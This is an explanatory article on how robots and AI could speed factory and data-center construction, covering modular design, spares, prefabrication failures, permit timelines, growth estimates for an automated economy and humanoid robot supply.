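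NVIDIA has removed the internal cables from its newest AI servers. Assembling one tray of the previous generation took about 100 minutes. In the new Vera Rubin trays, a circuit board replaces the cables, and connectors at the back join when someone slides the tray into the rack. StorageReview reports that assembly and servicing are 18 times faster, which would cut assembly to under six minutes per tray and save about 28 hours per 18-tray rack. Someone still has to connect two coolant hoses to each tray.

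NVIDIA had to change how it cooled the trays before it could get rid of the cables. Fast Company Middle East explains that removing the fans made room for the new board, which would have blocked the airflow in an air-cooled tray.

### Routes a robot can reach

Conduit makes cable even harder for a robot to handle because it hides most of the cable from view. Binder proposes laying out cable runs where a machine can reach them, so that nobody has to thread wire through conduit. In an open tray, for example, a robot could lay the cable from above and see its whole length. Data centers often replace some of the cable with busways, which are rigid power bars in a housing. Vertiv says its prefabricated overhead system is up to 85% faster to install, but crews still have to lift and join the sections.

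The designer also has to leave room for the robot. Subsea engineers leave clear space in line with a valve's drive stem so that a remotely operated vehicle can dock and turn the stem, according to Oilfield Wiki's *Creating Rov interface Requirements*. In a factory, that space costs money. Adding a 60-centimeter robot lane beside a pipe rack 120 centimeters wide increases the floor area the rack needs by half.

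*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for orbital data centers that robots would maintain, with human repair visits as a last resort. The robots would travel on rails and grip sockets. Fixed arms with overlapping reach could repair the mobile robots that bring them parts. If each of four robots is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, at least two will be available 99.95% of the time. The paper calls this estimate optimistic, since one software or power fault could stop all four.

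### Repair by replacement

Airlines rely on repair by replacement to keep planes flying. Many aircraft computers, pumps and instruments are line-replaceable units, which a mechanic can swap at the airport and send to a workshop for repair. Flight computers often slide into standard racks, with connectors at the back that join as the unit goes in. The mechanic still has to work out which unit is faulty, and sometimes removes a working one.

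Subsea robots do similar work. Oilfield Wiki's *ROT Configuration* lists valves, flow meters and control modules among the parts that remotely operated tools can exchange. Chip fabs already replace vacuum pumps as whole units. A self-aligning coupling that sealed when a robot closed one latch would remove most of the manual work with flanges and seals.

This method needs spares, which are much cheaper to keep when many machines share the same parts. Suppose each pump fails independently once every three years on average, and a workshop takes 30 days to repair it. The table shows how many spares the owner must keep so that one is ready for at least 95% of failures.

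| Identical pumps in use | Spares needed | Spares as a share of pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21 | 4% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

A factory full of unique machines would have to buy nearly everything twice.

### Why prefabrication sometimes fails

The American company Katerra tried to design, manufacture and construct buildings within one business. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2021 after spending more than $2 billion in just over six years, according to Architect Magazine's *Katerra’s $2 Billion Legacy*. Observers told Construction Dive that Katerra never persuaded developers and contractors to give up their usual subcontractors. Pro Builder's *Katerra Received $2 Billion in Funding* reports that the company also expanded quickly across states with different rules for off-site construction. Katerra blamed a lack of new business and funding after its lender collapsed.

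Uneven demand hurts a module factory more than an ordinary contractor, which can hire fewer people when work is scarce. If rent, machines and permanent staff make up 30% of a module's cost at full output, halving output raises the cost of each module by 30%. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to work on several projects at once, so that a planning or funding delay on one doesn't stop the factory.

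Modular nuclear construction had firm orders but no finished design. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor consists of hundreds of modules, and in 2008 an executive of Southern Company, which was planning two of the reactors at Vogtle, told regulators that factory work would make productivity go "way up", Design World reports. But modules from a factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, arrived with poor welds and the wrong dimensions, according to ENR.

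*Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vogtle's reactors needed more than 180 license amendments and that their cost rose from about $14 billion to $31 billion. The owners of a second project, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, abandoned it after spending over $9 billion. Inexperienced workers, weak management and Westinghouse's bankruptcy also contributed, so modules explain only part of the overrun.

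Late changes are more expensive with modules because work starts in several places at once. On a conventional site, a pipefitter can reroute a pipe that hasn't been installed yet, but a factory that has already built 30 rooms has to change all 30. Bontigui and colleagues found that customization can add about eight weeks even for data center modules, which are much simpler than reactors.

Small errors also add up where modules meet. Suppose ten modules stand in a row and each may be 3 millimeters too long or too short. If the errors are random, the far end will typically be out by

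3 mm × √10 ≈ 9 mm

If a factory makes every module 3 millimeters too long, the far end of a row of ten will be 30 millimeters out of place, while a bolt hole often has only about 2 millimeters of clearance. Site crews deal with this by trimming the last piece of pipe to fit or using a flexible hose, which is the kind of manual work that modules were meant to remove.

Smaller modules are easier to transport but create more of these joints. In the United States, a truck can travel without a special permit if it is at most 102 inches (2.6 meters) wide and weighs at most 80,000 pounds loaded, which leaves about 24 tons for the module. One of Schneider's 500-kilowatt power rooms weighs slightly more than that. Loads wider than about 16 feet can need a bridge review in each state on the route. The largest AP1000 modules weigh over 1,000 tons, so crews had to assemble them from smaller pieces at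 the site.

Building modules in a factory doesn't guarantee their quality. Module suppliers say that more than 95% of their work passes inspection the first time, compared with 60 to 70% of work done on site. But some data center operators and contractors told Bontigui and colleagues that modules have been unreliable, and sending a crew to fix one can use up the time saved by building it in a factory.

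### Could a new industrial base avoid the problem?

Binder argues that new industries could be designed from the start to avoid most dexterous work. Pins would guide each module into position, and fittings made for machines would connect it, so a robot wouldn't have to line anything up by feel. Work in hidden, cramped spaces would remain mainly in older plants, where people could keep doing some of it and owners could scrap equipment that was too awkward to repair.

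How soon older plants become a small part of industry depends on how fast it grows. If equipment lasts L years and the total stock grows by a fraction g each year, the share that is still old after t years is roughly

(1 − t/L) / (1 + g)^t

The table assumes that equipment lasts 25 years and that everything new is suitable for robots from the first day, which is generous.

| Annual growth of the stock | Old share after 3 years | Old share after 10 years |
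|---|---|---|
| 3% | 81% | 45% |
| 20% | 51% | 10% |
| 100% | 11% | Under 0.1% |

At ordinary growth rates, most equipment would still be old for years. At the much faster rates Binder has in mind, old equipment would soon be a small share of the total. But the first new factories would depend on today's steelworks, chip fabs and power stations, so a breakdown there could delay everything else. So far, companies use repair robots mainly in places people can't reach, according to *Maintenance automation* (2025).

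Even fairly new equipment can be hard for robots to work on. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) includes a test board modeled on a crowded data center rack, where a robot has to move a cable to the next port without disturbing the cables around it. Replacing such a rack might be easier than teaching a robot to service it, but few owners would replace a working refinery just so that robots could maintain it.

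Suppliers would also have to agree on connectors. The offshore industry had a strong reason to do so, yet it took a long time. In 2016, 14 years after the ISO standard, the American oil industry's standards body was still standardizing the shapes of hydraulic plugs already in use so that different manufacturers' parts would fit together (API, 2016). Onshore, a pump maker has little reason to pay for a robot-friendly coupling until its customers own robots, and customers may not buy robots until the equipment is suitable for robots to work on.

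A dominant company can speed up agreement on a standard. NVIDIA says more than 80 partners support the rack design behind its cable-free trays. A large chipmaker could refuse to buy tools that lack a standard connector. But data center operators haven't agreed on a single modular approach, and sites differ in voltage and size, as ABB's *The benefits of a modular approach* acknowledges.

First-of-a-kind plants are the hardest case, because engineers discover many design mistakes only during construction. China's first four AP1000 reactors had delays similar to Vogtle's. For the second series, Chinese engineers simplified the supply chain and changed the design to reduce tolerance problems in the structural modules. Spangler and colleagues found that these later projects reached construction milestones in 48% less time on average. Binder's economy would repeat a few standard designs, so most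 of its plants could benefit in the same way. The first plant of each type would still need people, or very dexterous robots, to make the parts fit.

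## How much faster could factories be built with robots doing part of the work?

If robots did 90% of the labor, the same workforce could build about ten times as many factories, because each would need only a tenth as much human labor. Each factory might still take nearly two thirds as long to build as it does now, because much of the critical path isn't labor.

### How many factories can one workforce build?

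Suppose robots take over a share s of the labor in every trade. Each factory then needs only 1 − s as much human work, so the same people can build

1 / (1 − s)

times as many.

| Share of labor robots do | Factories the same workers can build |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as many |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Automating the first 50% of the work doubles what a workforce can build, and so does going from 90% to 95%. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last of the work. Robots that take over one small task, such as drilling holes, make little difference to how much gets built.

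The human share of the work has to include time spent helping and repairing the robots. If robots do 90% of the work but need an hour of human attention for every ten hours of labor they replace, people still supply 19% of the hours. The same workforce can then build about five times as many factories, rather than ten times as many.

The formula also assumes that any worker can do any of the remaining jobs. In the forecast for Intel's Ohio project, electricians made up 24% of the peak workforce. If robots did 90% of everyone else's work and none of the electricians', total human labor would fall by 68%, and the formula would give 3.2 times as many factories. But the electricians could wire only as many factories as before, so the number built would not rise until other workers retrained as electricians.

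### How long does one factory take?

Robots get a factory open sooner only if they speed up tasks on the critical path. If they replace people and work at the same overall pace, they save labor, but the factory opens on the same day.

If labor sets the pace for a fraction f of a project that takes T months, and that part goes k times faster, the project takes

T × (1 − f + f/k)

As an illustration, take a 24-month project in which labor sets the pace for 40% of the time. If that part goes ten times faster, the project still takes 24 × (0.6 + 0.04), or about 15 months. The 40% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

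| Part limited by labor | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 months | 20 months | 19 months |
| 40% | 19 months | 15 months | 14 months |
| 70% | 16 months | 9 months | 7 months |

Permits, deliveries, concrete curing and testing take up the rest of the schedule. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, though crews can often start building on it earlier. A pressure test or trial production run has to last as long as the specification requires.

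Speeding up labor can also make another step, such as equipment delivery, the bottleneck. According to Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, equipment can take from a few weeks to more than a year to arrive. If a project needs a transformer that takes 18 months to deliver and two more to connect and test, the project will take at least 20 months, however fast robots do the other work.

It would also be hard to make labor ten times faster on a crowded site. At its peak, Intel's project would have needed ten times the work of 7,500 people. If those people worked 50 hours a week and robots worked 140, the robots would have to do the work of about 27,000 people at once. If each robot took five times as long as a person, the site would need about 134,000 robots. A large fab's cleanroom covers about 40,000 square meters, according to Semiconductor Digest, so the robots would hardly fit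 even if many of them worked elsewhere on the site. A tenfold gain would require faster robots as well as more of them.

### Why some countries already build faster

Some companies already use human workers to build factories in less than half the usual Western time. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026), found that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months in China and can take as little as 6 to 9, compared with two years or more in most Western countries.

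The best-known example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which Denain and Rivière say went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Tesla's own earnings report gave ten months, according to Sixth Tone's *Tesla’s Shanghai Gigafactory Ready for Production*. Binder gives 168 days, but PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) describes these as working days, from permitting to final electrical work, which is nearly eight months of five-day weeks.

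Tesla was similarly fast with a battery factory in the same city, which made its first product nine months after construction began, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. Its plant near Berlin took 22 months, from the start of construction in May 2020 to the opening in March 2022. DW's *Elon Musk hosts Tesla Gigafactory opening* reports that Tesla had hoped to produce cars there in summer 2021, but environmental concerns, especially about wastewater, delayed it.

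The same company built all three plants, so differences in technology probably explain little of the gap. Approvals explain some of it. Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024) reports that local officials planned the battery factory's whole approval process with Tesla before it formally began. Tesla also received preferential loans for the car plant, according to Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020).

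For chip fabs, Exyte's figures separate the paperwork from the building work. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives this breakdown:

| Region | Permits and design | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| Europe | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |
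| Taiwan | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |

If robots let an American contractor build as fast as a Taiwanese one, the fab would still take 27 months, because permits and design would take as long as before. General AI models could shorten the design work, but a public consultation or a regulator's review may have a fixed length.

Historical data show a smaller gap between countries. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) compared 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. In the 2010s, fabs took an average of 918 days from the start of construction to production in the United States, 675 in China and 642 in Taiwan. The American average was 665 days in the 1990s, so it rose 38% even as construction machinery and design software improved. Newer fabs are more complex, which probably explains part of the increase. VerWey blames permits for some of it, but these figures leave out most of the time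 companies spend waiting for permission to build, because they count only from the start of construction.

A Western company could therefore save many months without robots, by getting permits sooner and using experienced crews and suppliers. It can also convert an old plant. Denain and Rivière report that Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

But robots could help with one of the causes. Tom's Hardware attributes Taiwan's speed partly to building around the clock, which is expensive where night shifts cost more and fewer people want to work them. Robots that need little supervision could work those hours.

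### What AI could do with human workers

AI might also speed up construction by directing people, before robots can do the work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this AI-directed human labor in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and an AI would watch the job, tell each person what to do next and change the plan when a delivery was late.

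Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

- Workers could become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better-run organizations could add a factor of three, because the top companies are about three times as productive as the average one.
- The number of manual workers could double, as AI takes over office jobs and people move to physical ones.

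The product is 12, which they round to "about 10X". They call the work a rough research note, and the estimate is probably too high for construction. The best companies are more productive partly because they hire better workers and own better machines, so multiplying the first two gains counts part of that advantage twice. Measured gains from AI assistance have also been much smaller. The customer-support agents who got an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour.

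Still, construction has a lot of room for improvement, because craft workers spend at most 35 to 45% of their time on direct work. If better planning raised that from 40% to 60%, the same crews would install 50% more without anyone working faster. An AI planner could also shorten parts of the critical path that robots can't shorten, for example by ordering the transformer earlier or starting tests on one system while crews finish another.

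### Could an automated economy double every year?

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate, using two methods, that the number of robots could double about every year once AI controls them as skillfully as people control their own bodies.

The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half their stock of buildings and equipment. If all of it went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut that to a year or less. The second estimate is based on how soon a robot pays for itself. A $100,000 humanoid that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but they lengthen this to about a year to allow for building the robot factories. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they put the initial doubling time at "a few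 years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar answer from much more detailed data. It uses US input-output tables covering 402 industries to find the mix of industries that could expand fastest if all output were reinvested. With robots and chips replacing workers, this economy would double in roughly 15 months if plants kept their present hours, or 11 months if they ran around the clock (continuously compounded growth rates of 0.56 and 0.79 a year). The present economy grows far more slowly, mainly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces and would have nobody to staff the extra factories if it built them.

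Binder's calculations also show how much construction time matters. A company buys materials gradually during a project, so on average the materials sit unused for about half the construction time. The table combines this rule with Binder's growth rates for plants that run around the clock, assuming equipment takes about five weeks to deliver and install.

| Time to build a factory | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
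|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 0.66 | 13 months |
| 2 years | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 4 years | 0.48 | 17 months |

Building each factory in six months instead of two years shortens the doubling time by only about two months. An economy with enough robots can start many new factories before earlier ones are finished, so in the long run the number of factories a workforce can build matters more than how long each one takes.

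Construction time matters more at the beginning, because today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal to grow quickly. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures the economy's size by its energy output. If half of all output is invested, the first doubling takes 5.8 years when new capital takes a year on average to become useful, and 4.3 years when it takes six months. The second doubling takes only about 2.3 more years in the six-month case.

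An average can also hide a single slow industry. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed and that companies can offset long lead times by expanding sooner, but had not studied the question in detail. It seems worth studying, since a fab takes at least 19 months to build even in Taiwan.

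### Who does the work that is left?

Some tasks will probably remain hard to automate, but Binder thinks they won't limit growth much, because people whose jobs have disappeared can do them. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. This is the same calculation as the 95% row in the first table, and it also assumes that workers can move freely between jobs.

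The current labor market doesn't support that assumption over a few years. ENR's *Construction’s Labor ‘Relief’ Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools* reports that an industry group expected American builders to need 349,000 additional workers in 2026, the smallest gap since 2021. But data centers and other very large projects were still absorbing electricians and mechanical tradespeople. The engineering company Burns & McDonnell cites a forecast that the shortage of electricians will peak in 2027 at about 107,000. So a project can be held up by a shortage in one trade even when there is a surplus of workers overall.

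Some figures for the shortage are too high. Sherwood, testifying to Congress on behalf of a contractors' association that trains electricians, said the country needs 80,000 net new electricians every year for a decade. That would double the workforce of roughly 800,000, so the figure probably includes replacements for people who retire.

Slow training limits how fast the number of electricians can grow. Most US states license electricians, usually after an apprenticeship of four or five years, and many limit how many apprentices each licensed electrician can supervise. If each electrician trains one apprentice at a time and training takes four years, the number of electricians can at most double in that time, while an economy that doubles every year grows 16-fold. If electrical work grew as fast as the economy, robots would have to be doing about 88% of it by the end of the four years. If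 AI guidance cut training to one year, the number of electricians could also double every year, and robots would not need to do any of the work.

AI guidance might make such short training possible for many tasks. After a few weeks of training, someone wearing a camera could mount conduit under an AI's instructions and leave the live connections to a licensed electrician. But states would have to change their rules, and a beginner's mistakes with high voltage or toxic gas could be deadly, so Binder's reply is more convincing over ten years than over two.

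The growth estimates also depend on AGI. Binder assumes it from the start and wrote in August 2026 that current systems were "not close" to it. Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time depends on robots that can do physical work as well as people. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show explosive growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is, which seems right. The estimates are for how fast a fully automated economy would grow, so a contractor can't use them to work out how much time robots will save on a fab that opens in 2029.

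### Are there enough robots?

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A robot that works 7,000 hours a year and takes five times as long as a person does about as much work as a person does in 1,400 hours, before subtracting any time people spend helping it. All 16,000 would supply the equivalent of about 22 million hours of human work a year. Building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours, so the robots would need 16 to 21 months to build one, even if they could do every task.

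Machines other than humanoids can also help, including excavator kits, drilling robots and the roughly 570,000 robot arms that manufacturers make each year.

Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't expect this trend to be a reliable guide, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. In that case, they think that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

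Building robot factories would take much of the first year. The other main limit is the supply of reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Today's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. These estimates assume fairly simple hands. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, so robots suited to wiring and repair may be scarcer than robots suited to carrying boxes.

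A shortage of builders is less likely to hold up robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that building factories able to make 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers. Intel's project alone is forecast to employ roughly a fifth as many at its peak.

If manufacturers reached 1.5 million humanoids a year, the robots built in one year could do about 2.1 billion hours of work annually, enough to build 50 to 70 large fabs. The chip industry expected to start 18 fab projects in 2025, according to Semiconductor Digest. Builders would have to compete with warehouses and car plants for the robots, but a third of them would be enough to build every new fab at the 2025 pace.
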